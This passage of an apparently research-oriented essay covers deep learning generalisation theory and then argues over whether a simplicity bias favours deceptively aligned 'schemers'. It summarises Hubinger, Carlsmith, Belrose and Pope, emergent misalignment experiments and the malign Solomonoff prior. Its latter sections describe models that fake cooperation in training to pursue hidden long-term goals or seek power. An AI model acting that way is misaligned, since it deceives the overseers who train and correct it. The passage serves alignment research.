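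But tokens in the same document are not independent. If only whole documents count as examples, ten million documents of 1,000 tokens each provide ten million examples instead of ten billion, and the gap is about 32 times larger. Wilson cites *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2024), by Lotfi and colleagues, and later work that deals with the dependence between tokens. According to Wilson, such bounds now cover models with billions of weights and become tighter as models grow. He adds that Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues showed in 2025 that these kinds of bounds are consistent with the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how a language model's loss falls with more weights and data.

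These results show that large trained networks can have short enough descriptions to guarantee some generalisation. They give little support to the claim that networks have a universal prior, because the bound works with any code fixed in advance, including an ordinary file format. They also do not explain why training finds networks that compress well. A theory of deep learning would have to predict the trained network's compressed size before training.

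### Optimisers and the limits of complexity measures

The Occam bound covers every hypothesis at once, so it holds for every optimiser and cannot by itself explain why one works better than another. For example, the networks that Das and colleagues trained with plain SGD fitted the training images about equally well but differed widely in test accuracy, depending on the scale of their starting weights. An explanation based on description length would have to predict, from the optimiser and the starting weights, that the less accurate networks compress less well. If they compressed just as well, the explanation would be wrong.

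Researchers have tried many other measures of a network's complexity, including the size of its weights and how sharply the loss rises around them. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks. Some looked promising, and others failed surprisingly. But a good average can hide serious failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures in many separate environments, each varying some feature of training. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of a larger training set, but each of the 24 always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one environment. *Position* (2025) argues that many such measures are fragile.

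Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, prove that part of the problem is unavoidable. Suppose a formula C takes a training set and a function that fits it, and always gives a valid upper limit on that function's true error. Now consider a learner that returns whichever fitting function has the lowest C. The true function also fits the data, so

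the learner's error < C(learner's function) ≤ C(true function).

If a network can represent far more functions than the data can distinguish, this learner must do badly for many possible true functions. C must then be large for those functions, so the formula would give a poor score even to a learner that happened to return the true one and made no errors.

The full theorem uses the VC dimension d, the largest number of examples that a class of functions can label in every possible way. If the training set has at most d/2 examples, any formula that estimates the true error from only the training set and the learned function is off by at least about one eighth for at least 49% of combinations of learner and data source.

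A formula that also accounts for the learning algorithm can do better, but Gastpar and colleagues prove that it faces a trade-off. If an algorithm learns a suitable subset of the parity functions, no formula can estimate its error to within 0.25 across all data sources. For a similar family of functions with 11 labels instead of two, no formula can estimate the error to within 0.45. Such an algorithm can do well on some sources, but we can't tell from a small training set whether the current source is one of them.

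None of this refutes the Occam bound, which is valid for every function but loose for those with long descriptions. A theory of deep learning needs to specify the data sources and training methods for which it is meant to be accurate, but these need not include every conceivable source. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that future work concentrate on such combinations of source and method. A universal-prior theory would naturally cover sources with short programs. It would then fail if a network trained by the stated method generalised badly on such a source, as happens with parity.

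### Charging for running time

Solomonoff's prior takes no account of how long a program runs, whereas every network has a limited number of steps. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a speed prior in 2002 that favours fast programs. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study his version and introduce another,

S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))/t(p, x),

where the sum runs over programs p that print x, ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits, and t(p, x) is the number of steps it takes. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit to the program.

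How a prior penalises running time can change which programs it favours. Suppose a 40-bit program takes 2⁵⁰ steps to print some data, and a 60-bit program takes 2¹⁰. Solomonoff's prior gives the slow program about a million times more weight than the fast one, while the new speed prior does the reverse. Schmidhuber's version, which in effect counts each bit of program length twice, gives them equal weight up to a constant factor.

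The new speed prior keeps most of Solomonoff's guarantee for programs that run reasonably fast. If a 60-bit program prints the first n symbols in n² steps, the prior gives it a weight of 2⁻⁶⁰/n². By dominance, the total log loss is at most 60 + 2 log₂n bits, or about 100 bits for a million symbols, compared with 60 under Solomonoff's prior. If the program takes 2ⁿ steps, the bound rises to 60 + n bits, which is more than the loss from guessing.

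Unlike Solomonoff's prior, speed priors are computable, but Filan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can approximate either version in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length). The proof assumes that such an algorithm exists and applies Putnam's construction to it. A fast program could then generate the resulting sequence, so the speed prior would have to learn to predict the sequence and also get every symbol wrong, which is impossible. The known method for computing the new version takes a doubly exponential number of steps.

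A practical learner thus cannot have the full guarantee of a speed prior. Filan and colleagues describe an older approach by Vladimir Vovk, which sets limits on running time and description length beforehand. The resulting predictor runs in polynomial time but has no guarantee for sources beyond those limits. This seems a better model of a network with a fixed number of layers, since no amount of data can make up for computation steps the network lacks. A theory should state such limits, or its penalty on running time, in advance. The theory would fail if regret on fast and slow programs of the same length did not differ as predicted.

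Even a prior that penalises running time does not account for the computation needed to find the program. For example, a pseudorandom generator might stretch a random 256-bit seed into a million bits. A program containing the seed and the generator's code is short and fast, so a predictor using either Solomonoff's prior or the speed prior would learn the string after losing little more than 256 bits plus the length of that code. But a learner with realistic resources cannot search 2²⁵⁶ seeds. If the generator is secure, meaning that no fast test can tell its output from coin tosses, the learner will do hardly better than guessing on all million bits. Cryptographers assume that some generators are secure in this sense.

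Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define a measure that treats this string as almost entirely random. They consider a random source of data X and all probabilistic programs that run within a time limit T. Let P* be the program that minimises

length of P + expected log loss of P on X.

The length of P* is the epiplexity of X, the amount of structure that an observer with time T can extract. The expected log loss of P* is the time-bounded entropy, the part that remains unpredictable. For coin tosses, the best program gives each symbol a probability of one half, so the time-bounded entropy is high and the epiplexity is close to zero. Finzi and colleagues prove nearly the same for the output of a secure generator with a random seed, for an observer with polynomial time. The output's ordinary entropy is only 256 bits, because the seed contains all the randomness.

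Limited time can also make the best hypothesis longer. In Conway's Game of Life, a few short rules determine how a grid of cells changes. With enough time, an observer could predict a distant state by running the rules. An observer with less time could do better by learning how gliders and other predictable shapes move, which takes a longer program than the rules. Finzi and colleagues conclude that a model can learn more structure than there is in the process that generated its data. This is a problem for any theory on which the trained network contains the shortest program for the data, because even an ideal learner with limited time might prefer a longer one.

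To estimate epiplexity, Finzi and colleagues train networks and add up how much the loss on each new token exceeds the final loss. For example, if a network's loss averages 5 bits per token over a million training tokens and ends at 4, the estimate is a million bits. If the network has ten million weights, storing them at 16 bits each would take 160 million bits. This method separates structure from noise heuristically. A more rigorous method trains a student network on data from a teacher network and adds up the differences between their predictions. The two methods often rank datasets similarly.

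The formal definition assumes the best program is available without search, while the estimates depend on what gradient descent finds. Finzi and colleagues mention in a footnote that one could restrict the programs to those a given optimiser can reach on a given architecture. That restriction would bring the definition much closer to deep learning, but make theorems about it harder to prove.

### Inputs unlike the training data

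The Occam bound limits the average error on new examples from the same distribution as the training data. Suppose two networks give the same correct answers on ordinary photographs, but the second gives a wrong answer whenever there is a small blue square in the corner. No training photograph has such a square. The exception adds perhaps 100 bits to a description of 8 million bits, which raises the bound by less than a millionth when there are a billion examples. The two networks therefore have practically the same guarantee. But if every photograph in actual use has a blue square, the second network will always be wrong. The theorem still holds, because it only covers photographs without squares. More generally, the bound allows errors on every input of a kind that never occurs in the training distribution.

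Unlike the Occam bound, a universal prior would make a prediction here. It would give the second network 2¹⁰⁰ times less weight than the first, and the training data could not change that ratio. To use this prediction in practice, a theory would also have to show that training follows the prior.

Researchers could test the prediction with pairs of rules that agree on every training input and disagree elsewhere. On the machine chosen in advance, one rule should have a program, say, 20 bits shorter than the other's. If training followed the universal prior, it would choose the shorter rule about a million times as often as the longer one. If a quarter of the trained networks followed the longer rule, the theory would be wrong for that machine and training method. Teney and colleagues used a task of roughly this form, with a digit and a coloured band, but they ranked the networks by measures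 such as frequency and compressibility and did not compare the two rules by program length.

Finzi and colleagues report that datasets with higher epiplexity tend to produce models that do better on unfamiliar tasks, and that this helps explain why training on text transfers more widely than training on images. They argue that a model that has extracted more structure has more parts to reuse. They stress that epiplexity does not guarantee success on any particular task, because the extracted structure may be irrelevant to it.

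### Why would architecture matter?

If every architecture had a nearly universal prior, replacing one with another would be like changing the reference machine, and would add at most a fixed number of bits to the description of any dataset. But architecture matters a great deal in practice. In experiments by Goldblum and colleagues, GoogLeNet, a small convolutional network, did well on CIFAR-10 but poorly on the much larger ImageNet. ViT-B/16, a large image transformer, did significantly worse than GoogLeNet on CIFAR-10 but better on ImageNet.

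A defender can answer that a fixed number of bits may still be large compared with the data. Goldblum and colleagues note that 280 characters of code can specify a vision model close to the state of the art. That is about 2,240 bits, not counting the software library the code relies on. The labels of 1,000 images in ten classes take about 3,300 bits, so a learner that had to discover the design from those labels would be at a serious disadvantage. With a million images in 1,000 classes, the labels take about 10 million bits, and the disadvantage would be negligible. The same answer applies to data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the data to the training set. Mirrored photographs give the network the information that a mirrored cat is still a cat, which it would otherwise need more examples to learn.

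Researchers can test whether two architectures' total log losses differ only by a constant by tracking the gap as the number of examples grows. Suppose one architecture's total is 10,000 bits lower after 100,000 examples, a lead of 0.1 bits per example. If the two differ only by a constant, the total lead should stop growing, so after a million examples it would be about 0.01 bits per example. If the lead stayed at 0.1 bits per example, it would reach 100,000 bits, and at least one of the architectures would lack the universal guarantee for that source.

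Another possible answer is that architectures have similar priors but differ in how easily gradient descent finds the functions that generalise well. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Teney and colleagues measured large differences between architectures with random weights, before any training. To separate the effect of the prior from that of gradient descent, researchers could compare each architecture's performance under posterior sampling and under gradient descent, though only for networks small enough to sample.

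There is evidence that architectures have some bias that is useful beyond the tasks people designed them for. Goldblum and colleagues turned each row of data tables, on subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays, into an image with one pixel per column. Neighbouring pixels had no special relation, which removed the usual advantage of convolutional networks. A small convolutional network still predicted the labels well, and a bound based on its compressed size nearly matched its test error. Goldblum and colleagues attribute almost all of this success to a preference for low complexity. The bound shows that the trained networks were simple enough to generalise. It doesn't show that the architecture favours every short program, because a narrower bias could also be useful for both photographs and flight delays.

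### A rival account without a universal prior

Wilson argues that the generalisation puzzles of deep learning need no new theory. He holds that a learner should be able to represent almost any function but have a soft inductive bias, meaning that it favours some solutions without ruling out others.

Wilson's main example is a polynomial with terms up to x¹⁵ and a penalty on large coefficients that increases with the power of x. If the data lie on a straight line, the penalised polynomial fits a straight line. If they follow a more complicated curve, it uses higher powers as needed. It did at least as well as both a second-degree polynomial and an unpenalised one of degree 15 on three problems, with training sets of various sizes. A version of degree 150 can also fit pure noise perfectly. Wilson then reproduces another experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who altered some of the CIFAR-10 labels,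 but he uses a Gaussian process instead of a neural network. The Gaussian process fits all the labels, and its test accuracy falls gradually as more of them are wrong.

This penalised polynomial is nowhere near universal. A short program can compute a step function, which a polynomial can only approximate with many terms. The ability to fit noise and still generalise on real data is therefore not evidence for a universal prior, since a much weaker bias can produce it. Wilson does use Solomonoff's prior to calculate bounds, and he agrees with Goldblum and colleagues that networks favour low complexity. But he points out that the prior in the bound need not be the one the network uses, since a poor match only makes the bound looser.

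The account's weakness is that it doesn't specify which soft bias deep networks have. Ebtekar and colleagues object that a soft bias over a universal class of functions ensures some function fits the data, but prevents overfitting only if the bias suits the problem. Specifying the bias after seeing the results explains no more than choosing a reference machine at that point would.

Wilson accepts the volume hypothesis and concludes that an optimiser would have to be actively adversarial to find a bad solution. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Das and colleagues, in which plain SGD with large starting weights found bad solutions even though it wasn't designed to.

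Wilson also lists things that are still poorly understood, such as why networks learn useful features so efficiently and why in-context learning works on such a wide range of tasks. A universal-prior theory could justify its extra assumptions by explaining these. Researchers could also test it directly against simpler accounts by using each to predict how many examples a network needs to learn various new targets. Before training, they would rank the targets separately by program length on a fixed machine, circuit size, Lempel-Ziv complexity and share of high frequencies. The informative targets are those whose rankings differ. The remainder task of Teney and colleagues provides some, and program length predicts learning poorly there, since ReLU networks learned only one of three targets whose programs are almost equally long.

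## Would a simplicity prior select aligned or deceptive models?

Training adjusts behaviour, so it cannot distinguish between two goals that lead to the same behaviour on every training example. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) describes an agent that was rewarded for reaching a gold coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and the agent learned to go right. "Get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, and only moving the coin would reveal which goal the agent had learned.

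More levels of the same kind would not help, because they fit both goals equally well. The inductive bias alone determines which goal the model learns, as with the two photograph classifiers that differ only when there is a blue square.

Developers can fix the coin game by moving the coin in some training levels. Deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because this serves a different goal, may have no such fix. A competent deceptive model does what the developers want in every situation it classifies as training, so examples that distinguish it from an aligned model are hard to construct. If training favours short programs, the outcome depends on which of the two models has the shorter program.

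### Hubinger's argument

Hubinger assumes that developers will eventually train models in environments so hard and varied that a model can do well only if it fully understands what they want. This would eliminate mistakes like the one in the coin game. He then compares three kinds of model that all behave perfectly in training. An internally aligned model has the intended goal built in. A corrigibly aligned model has the goal of finding out what the developers want and doing it. A deceptively aligned model has some unrelated long-term goal, and cooperates during training so that it survives to pursue that goal later.

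He first supposes that path dependence is low, so that training reaches the same simple solution whatever route it takes. He divides a model into a picture of the world, a planning procedure and an objective. All three kinds of model need to understand the world and plan well, so he treats those two parts as equally long in each and attributes any difference in program length to the objective.

| Kind of model | What the objective must specify | What training must do if path dependence is high |
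|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | The whole intended goal | Perfect the model's early rules of thumb before it learns about its own training |
| Corrigibly aligned | A reliable pointer to what the developers want | Replace the rules of thumb with a pointer, then correct the pointer many times |
| Deceptively aligned | Any simple long-term goal | Turn an existing rule of thumb into a long-term goal |

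The first two objectives get longer as the developers' wishes get more complicated, while the third stays the same length. Hubinger concludes that the deceptive model has the shortest program when the task is complicated enough. He makes an exception for simple tasks such as predicting text, and guesses that pretraining on text alone will not produce deception.

A deceptive model needs extra steps every time it runs, because it has to work out that cooperating serves its goal. A preference for fast programs would therefore disfavor it. Hubinger doubts that developers could impose such a preference without hurting performance too much, since networks only just large enough to fit their data often have the worst test error.

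If path dependence is high, Hubinger compares how training would reach each kind of model instead of how long each model's description is. Early in training, a model picks up rough rules of thumb, such as "gold things are good". To become internally aligned, it must perfect these rules before it learns that it is being trained. Hubinger finds this unlikely because each refinement improves performance less than the one before. A model with a pointer to its developers' wishes is easier to reach, but the pointer can be wrong in many small ways, each of which takes further training to correct. The route to deception takes a single change, which extends the goal "get gold" from the present episode to all future time. If the model understands its training, it would then cooperate fully at once, and nothing in the data would alter its goal after that.

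Hubinger leans slightly towards thinking that training has low path dependence, but he expects deception by default whether path dependence is low or high. His evidence for low path dependence includes grokking and Mingard and colleagues' comparison of trained networks with posterior samples. Neither shows that training selects short programs, and gradient descent can fail to find the short program that computes parity.

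In Carlsmith's (2023) *Scheming AIs*, the other case depends on whether gradient descent can turn a short-term goal into a long-term one in small steps. Carlsmith compares this to making tiny changes to the brain of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future, hoping to make him care about the distant future instead. Gradient descent makes changes that immediately improve performance, and a slightly longer time horizon may not improve it. Carlsmith does not rule this out, because intuitions about what small steps can reach are unreliable in spaces with billions of dimensions.

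### What a 20-bit advantage is worth

Hubinger says nobody knows how strongly training favours deceptive models. If the advantage is 10 bits, he thinks fairly modest changes to training might overcome it, but an advantage of 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different way of training. Such figures are only meaningful relative to a particular reference machine.

Suppose that on some machine U the deceptive model's program takes 1,000 bits and the aligned model's takes 1,020. The universal prior then gives the deceptive program 2²⁰ (about a million) times the weight of the aligned one. If both models behave identically in training, the ratio is the same at the end.

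We can build a second machine, V, that reads the first bit of a program and then uses U to run the rest. If the first bit is 0, V runs the remaining bits on U unchanged. If it is 1, V puts the aligned program's first 20 bits in front of the remaining bits and runs the result on U. The deceptive program takes 1,001 bits on V. The aligned program also takes 1,001, because V supplies 20 of its 1,020 bits and the leading 1 adds one. The odds are now even, although neither model has changed. V is universal, and a translator between the two machines needs little more than those 20 bits.

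Kolmogorov expected description lengths to differ by hundreds of bits between reasonable machines, which is enough to cancel or reverse an advantage of 20 bits, or two and a half characters of ordinary text. The invariance theorem allows one program to get longer by the full constant while the other gets shorter by the same amount. With a constant of 300 bits, a change of machine could therefore erase an advantage of up to 600 bits, but not one of 10,000 bits.

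Someone who argues that deceptive models are likely because they are simple has to name a measure of simplicity, estimate the complexity of both deceptive and aligned models by that measure, and give evidence that training favors models that are simple by that measure. Without a named measure, the argument does not determine which model is simpler. The same requirements apply to anyone who argues that aligned models are simpler.

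Carlsmith also complains that "simplicity" is vague, and he distinguishes several meanings. Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to rewrite the network's algorithm in a programming language. Carlsmith prefers to count the weights the network uses for the algorithm, because the network has a limited number of weights and any left over can help it earn more reward. He also warns against calling a hypothesis simple merely because it is probable.

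Carlsmith then estimates how many weights a deceptive model could save. If a model with a trillion weights uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes no more than about a million weights. But a deceptive model also needs the concept of honesty, because it has to pass as honest. It saves only the weights that would connect that concept to its motivation. Hubinger describes this connection as a pointer. Even if the model had 2⁵⁰ concepts to choose from, a pointer would take no more than 50 bits on average. At one weight per bit, that is one twenty-billionth of the network. Carlsmith concludes that deceptive models probably can have simpler goals, but that the difference may be very small.

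How much a 50-bit difference matters depends on how simplicity affects training. It saves a negligible number of weights, but if training selected models with probability proportional to 2^(−length), the shorter model would be about 10¹⁵ times as likely. Carlsmith explicitly declines to assume that training works this way, while Hubinger's argument comes close to requiring it. They could therefore agree on the length of every model and still disagree about which one training would produce.

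Carlsmith also points out that if training strongly favoured the simplest long-term goal, and the path training took did not matter, the model's goal might have nothing to do with the training task. A model trained to collect gold coins could end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen, if that were the easiest goal to specify. He is sceptical of this, and in most accounts of deception the model instead pursues a distorted version of something that training rewarded.

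### Counting goals

Another argument for expecting deception doesn't depend on program length. Carlsmith uses the word "schemer" for a deceptive model that seeks power for itself or other AI systems. He reasons that almost any long-term goal could lead a model to scheme, because cooperating in training would be a useful first step towards that goal. Models that behave well for other reasons need fairly specific goals, so there are many more possible schemers and, other things being equal, training should produce one.

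Carlsmith does not accept this strict version because it assumes that training is equally likely to select any individual model. Similarly, if Bob's area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, that is only weak evidence about where he ate, because he might prefer either cuisine. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version, in which the many ways a model could become a schemer are a reason to take the possibility seriously unless there is a good argument against it.

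Carlsmith also shows how quickly training might overcome a large numerical advantage for schemers. Suppose they outnumber other well-behaved models by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, and each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of candidates. A hundred steps would then be enough, and a large training run may have a million. But this works only if training puts schemers at a disadvantage, because steps that treat both kinds of model alike leave the ratio unchanged. His main candidate for that disadvantage is the extra reasoning that scheming requires. If that reasoning increased a schemer's log loss by a hundred-thousandth of a bit per example, ten million examples would add up to the necessary 100 bits.

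Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalise. They take a network trained on 992 examples of four-digit addition. There are 100 million possible problems, and about 10^430,096,561 functions that give the right answers to those 992. Almost all of these functions fail on most other problems, yet the network learned to add. Training can also find solutions that generalise poorly, as researchers have shown by rewarding a network for doing badly on held-out data. The solutions they found had nearly perfect training accuracy and less than 53% test accuracy on a two-way choice, and were close in weight space to an ordinary solution that scored 98.5%.

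Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when nothing is known to favour any of them. The results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. Three ways of choosing the chord each treat some set of possibilities evenly, but they give different answers. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random within the circle.

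The objection defeats the strict argument, because that argument counts functions uniformly, and nothing can be learned under a uniform prior in the 19-element example. But the number of goals could still matter under a better prior. In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger and others defend a count weighted by simplicity, which relies on the same free bits as Bushnaq's argument about short programs.

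Suppose a schemer's program consists of m bits that make it pursue some long-term goal and cooperate in training, followed by 100 bits that specify the goal. There are 2¹⁰⁰ such programs, each with a weight of 2^(−m − 100), so their total weight is 2^(−m). If the corresponding part of an aligned model's program takes a bits, the odds in favour of a schemer are 2^(a − m), which doesn't depend on the number of possible goals. With m = 60 and a = 40, the aligned model is about a million times as likely as all the schemers combined, even though they outnumber it by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. With the two lengths swapped, the schemers combined are about a million times as likely as the aligned model.

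The weighted count therefore reduces to Hubinger's comparison of lengths, so it also depends on the choice of machine. It depends too on what m includes, since long-term planning and convincing deception may take a lot of code. One commenter replies that anyone worried about powerful AI already assumes the model has these abilities, so only the code needed to direct them at a goal should count.

Belrose and Pope doubt that networks have a separate part that holds a goal. They argue that training a whole network for its task usually works better than assembling it from reusable parts, so what people call a model's goal may be just a description of many learned habits. Even a system with an explicit objective need not pursue it as a person would. They imagine a hospital program that generates many treatment plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. More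 searching would find plans that exploit the classifier's errors, such as cleaning the operating room forever without operating, but they see no reason why it would find a plan to blackmail the hospital. If they are right, we can't divide a program into m bits of machinery and 100 bits of goal, and Hubinger's three-part model fails too.

Their answer to simplicity arguments is less convincing. They offer another parody, in which training should prefer memorising to adding because a network that memorises can do something very simple outside its training set, such as always giving the same answer. But memorising takes a longer program, since storing 992 sums takes about 14,000 bits, far more than an ordinary program for addition. A schemer needs no such table, because it can work out the right behaviour from its knowledge of the world.

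The success of deep learning on test data is also weaker evidence against scheming than Belrose and Pope suggest. A network that has only memorised its training data fails on new problems from the same source, so researchers notice. A schemer would pass that test and misbehave only where it had something to gain. Good generalisation shows that networks have a strong bias towards useful functions, but not what that bias favours in situations unlike training. Belrose and Pope put the probability that future systems will spontaneously scheme at perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting one argument for expecting scheming cannot justify a number that low. It would have to be supported by evidence about inductive bias, which they only sketch.

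### When a simpler solution beats a more accurate one

The competing models discussed so far fit the data equally well. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) argues that a bias towards simplicity can produce a misaligned model even when the data favour the aligned one. The paper uses singular learning theory, so "simple" here means having a low learning coefficient, which does not necessarily imply a short program.

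Consider two regions of the space of weights. One contains a complicated solution that follows the developers' intentions exactly, and the other a simple solution that cuts corners. Let ΔL be the extra log loss of the simple solution per example, in bits, and Δλ the amount by which its learning coefficient is lower. After n examples, the Bayesian odds in favour of the simple solution are approximately 2 to the power of

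Δλ log₂n − nΔL,

leaving out terms that grow more slowly. The first term rewards simplicity and grows slowly, while the second penalises errors and grows in proportion to n. The posterior prefers the simple solution as long as n/log₂n is less than Δλ/ΔL.

Suppose Δλ = 1,000 and ΔL = 0.01. After a million examples, the simple solution has an advantage of 19,932 bits for simplicity and a disadvantage of 10,000 bits for errors, so it has much higher posterior probability. The two terms are equal at about 2.1 million examples, and beyond that the accurate solution is more probable. After four million, its advantage is about 18,000 bits.

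The shift can come much later if the errors are rare. Suppose the two solutions differ on only one example in a million, where the simple one's loss is one bit higher. With the same Δλ, the posterior then favours the simple solution until about 35 billion examples. If developers collect enough of these unusual cases to make up 2% of the data, the shift comes after about a million examples. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay reports that in the coin game, randomising the coin's position in a couple of per cent of training levels was enough to make the agent go for the coin, which fits this pattern.

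Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think alignment training is especially prone to this problem. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, and a rule that ignores most of them may still fit nearly all of the data. Even if perfectly aligned behaviour is the only optimum, training on finite data may produce a simplified version of it. When ΔL is zero, as it is for a perfect deceiver, the second term vanishes, and more data of the same kind only strengthens the preference for the solution with the lower coefficient.

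The formula describes Bayesian learning. To connect it with gradient descent, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite experiments by Carroll and colleagues on small transformers that learned to solve regression problems in context. The transformers first approached a general solution with a lower estimated learning coefficient, then moved to one with a higher coefficient that memorised the training problems. The formula predicts this order if more training steps act like more data. This resemblance in one simplified setting does not prove that the formula applies to gradient descent. The simpler solution was also the one that generalised, so the mechanism that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues fear produced the better result here.

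### Harm that spreads from narrow training

Developers have found that when they train a finished language model further on examples of one kind of bad behaviour, such as insecure code, the model may start to behave badly on unrelated subjects too, which is known as emergent misalignment. The training data are just as consistent with a model that writes insecure code and is otherwise unchanged.

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), further training on risky financial advice raised the rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% in Llama-3.3-70B, a language model with 70 billion weights. The model's average alignment score fell from 98.7 to 45.2, and its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

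A preference for short programs would explain this. "Give harmful advice" is a shorter instruction than "give harmful advice about money and good advice about everything else", which needs a condition and an exception. But that preference alone would predict more misalignment, since most of the model's answers were still not misaligned.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of emergent misalignment in the training process, the original model and the data. They varied the learning schedule of one narrow training task to see whether training could reach a solution that did less damage elsewhere. They found no run that learned the task strongly, stayed better aligned on other subjects, and had a similar or lower training loss. This suggests that the broad solution is easy to reach by many routes. It doesn't prove that the narrow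 one is more complex, because training can miss a good solution, as it did in Shaw and colleagues' experiment.

A more direct test is to train a second copy of the model on the same advice, with a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects, and measure how far each copy's weights have to move to reach the same training loss. If the weights of this narrow copy have to move further, weight decay and a limited number of training steps both favour the broad solution. If the narrow copy then drifts towards broad misalignment once the penalty is removed, the broad solution is also more stable. However, the test would measure how easily one pretrained model learns each solution, not program length.

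Other findings by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also suggest that the pretrained model is an important source of the bias. The original model's internal activity on a test question helped to predict how aligned its answer would be after narrow training. Narrow training also shifted the model's internal activity in similar directions on training questions and on unrelated test questions. The activation steering experiment is consistent with this, because a direction associated with honesty, taken from the original model, could still steer the narrowly trained model. Two versions of the method raised honesty to 79.4% and 74.6%, above the original level, but reduced the rate of misaligned answers only to 24.2% and 20.8%.

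Pretraining on human text could produce all of this without any general preference for short programs. In books and forums, people who give reckless financial advice are probably not especially honest about other things. A model that has learned this association can use the new examples as evidence about what kind of speaker it should imitate. In Ebtekar and colleagues' terms, "be a harmful speaker" is easy to reach from the model's information vantage point. Emergent misalignment is therefore good evidence that a bias inherited from pretraining affects how new behaviour spreads, but we can infer little from it about the function prior of an untrained network.

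### The case for neutrality

Some people expect simplicity to have almost no effect on whether a model's values are good, since the definition of program length doesn't refer to human welfare. A preference for simple rules determines how far a model extends what it has learned, which can be good or bad depending on what it learned. For example, developers often train language models to follow instructions mainly in English, and the models then follow instructions in other languages too. Emergent misalignment involves the same kind of generalization, but with harmful results.

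A weaker preference for simplicity would not clearly be safer. A model that learned good behaviour as a long list of cases might do well in familiar situations and fail in new ones. A model that learned a single general goal would pursue it in every situation, including those where the developers had specified it badly. For example, a system told to increase the value of a portfolio might find that starting a war would do so. Changing the strength of the simplicity bias may therefore reduce one of these risks while increasing the other.

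Carlsmith argues that the usual case for simplicity may not carry over to goals. A preference for simple theories helps a learner predict the world if the world follows simple patterns. But unless there are objective moral facts, there is no true goal for a simple one to match. A network may still be biased toward simple goals, but the bias's usefulness for prediction is no evidence that it leads to good goals.

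The complexity of human values is a good reason to expect a simplicity prior to disfavor them if training starts from nothing and selects goals by their total length. The simplest possible goal would almost certainly not be one that people want. This argument is much weaker for a model that has already learned from human text what honesty and helpfulness are. Such a model's goal only has to point to a concept it already has, and Carlsmith estimates that the pointers to different concepts differ in length by a few dozen bits at most. Frequent use in training could also give the developers' intended concepts shorter pointers than an irrelevant concept such as hydrogen.

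Another objection is that the training data also affect what a model learns. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note that gaining power and resources is useful for many goals, so examples of it may be common in the data future systems learn from. A model that favours general patterns might learn this one even if nobody meant to teach it. The harm would then come from the bias and the data together, and developers might reduce it by changing the data.

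It seems most reasonable to start by assuming that a simplicity prior favors neither aligned nor deceptive models, because the arguments on both sides depend on measures of simplicity that nobody has tied to training. But a prior that is neutral towards human values in general can still decide the outcome of a particular training run. If two models behave identically on all of the data, even an accidental difference of 20 bits in length would determine which one a learner following the prior chose. Someone who knew only that the learner preferred simple programs could not predict which model that would be.

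## Could hypotheses inside a universal prior be hostile?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2016 blog post that deception could also arise inside Solomonoff's prior, without any trained network. Some short programs describe whole worlds, and some of those worlds may contain intelligent beings. If these beings worked out that someone elsewhere was using their world's output to make predictions, they could choose the output to gain influence. Solomonoff induction might then predict well for years but mislead its users when an important decision depended on it. Researchers call a prior with this flaw malign. The page *Malign Prior Arguments* on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate has taken place, lists ten posts written between 2018 and 2025.

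### How a short program could contain an adversary

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) considers programs that predict what a person will type next. One program simulates the person and the surrounding room. Another simulates the whole universe from its beginning and then picks out the typing. The second program takes far more computation but may be shorter, because the first has to list every detail of the room. A third program simulates a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours. Solomonoff's prior ignores running time, so the third program gets the most weight if it is the shortest.

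Xu illustrates such detours with an awkward version of Python in which programmers must type every letter of code ten times, except inside quotation marks. A program that prints "Hello, world!" directly takes 67 characters. Python also has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as code, so a program can put ordinary Python inside quotation marks and print the same message in 66. Longer programs save more. If the awkward language had some safety feature that ordinary Python lacked, nearly all the shortest programs would bypass it.

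The argument has several premises. Simple laws must be able to produce intelligent life, as Xu thinks the rules of Conway's Game of Life might. The inhabitants must discover that their universe has a short description, and therefore some weight in universal priors elsewhere. They must care about what happens in other universes. They must also find events in their world that a short program could read as output, and control those events well enough to reproduce all the data a predictor has received so far. Then they can give a false answer when it matters. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a case that would tempt them, in which people use an inductor to predict what a person in a sealed room will write after a year of thought.

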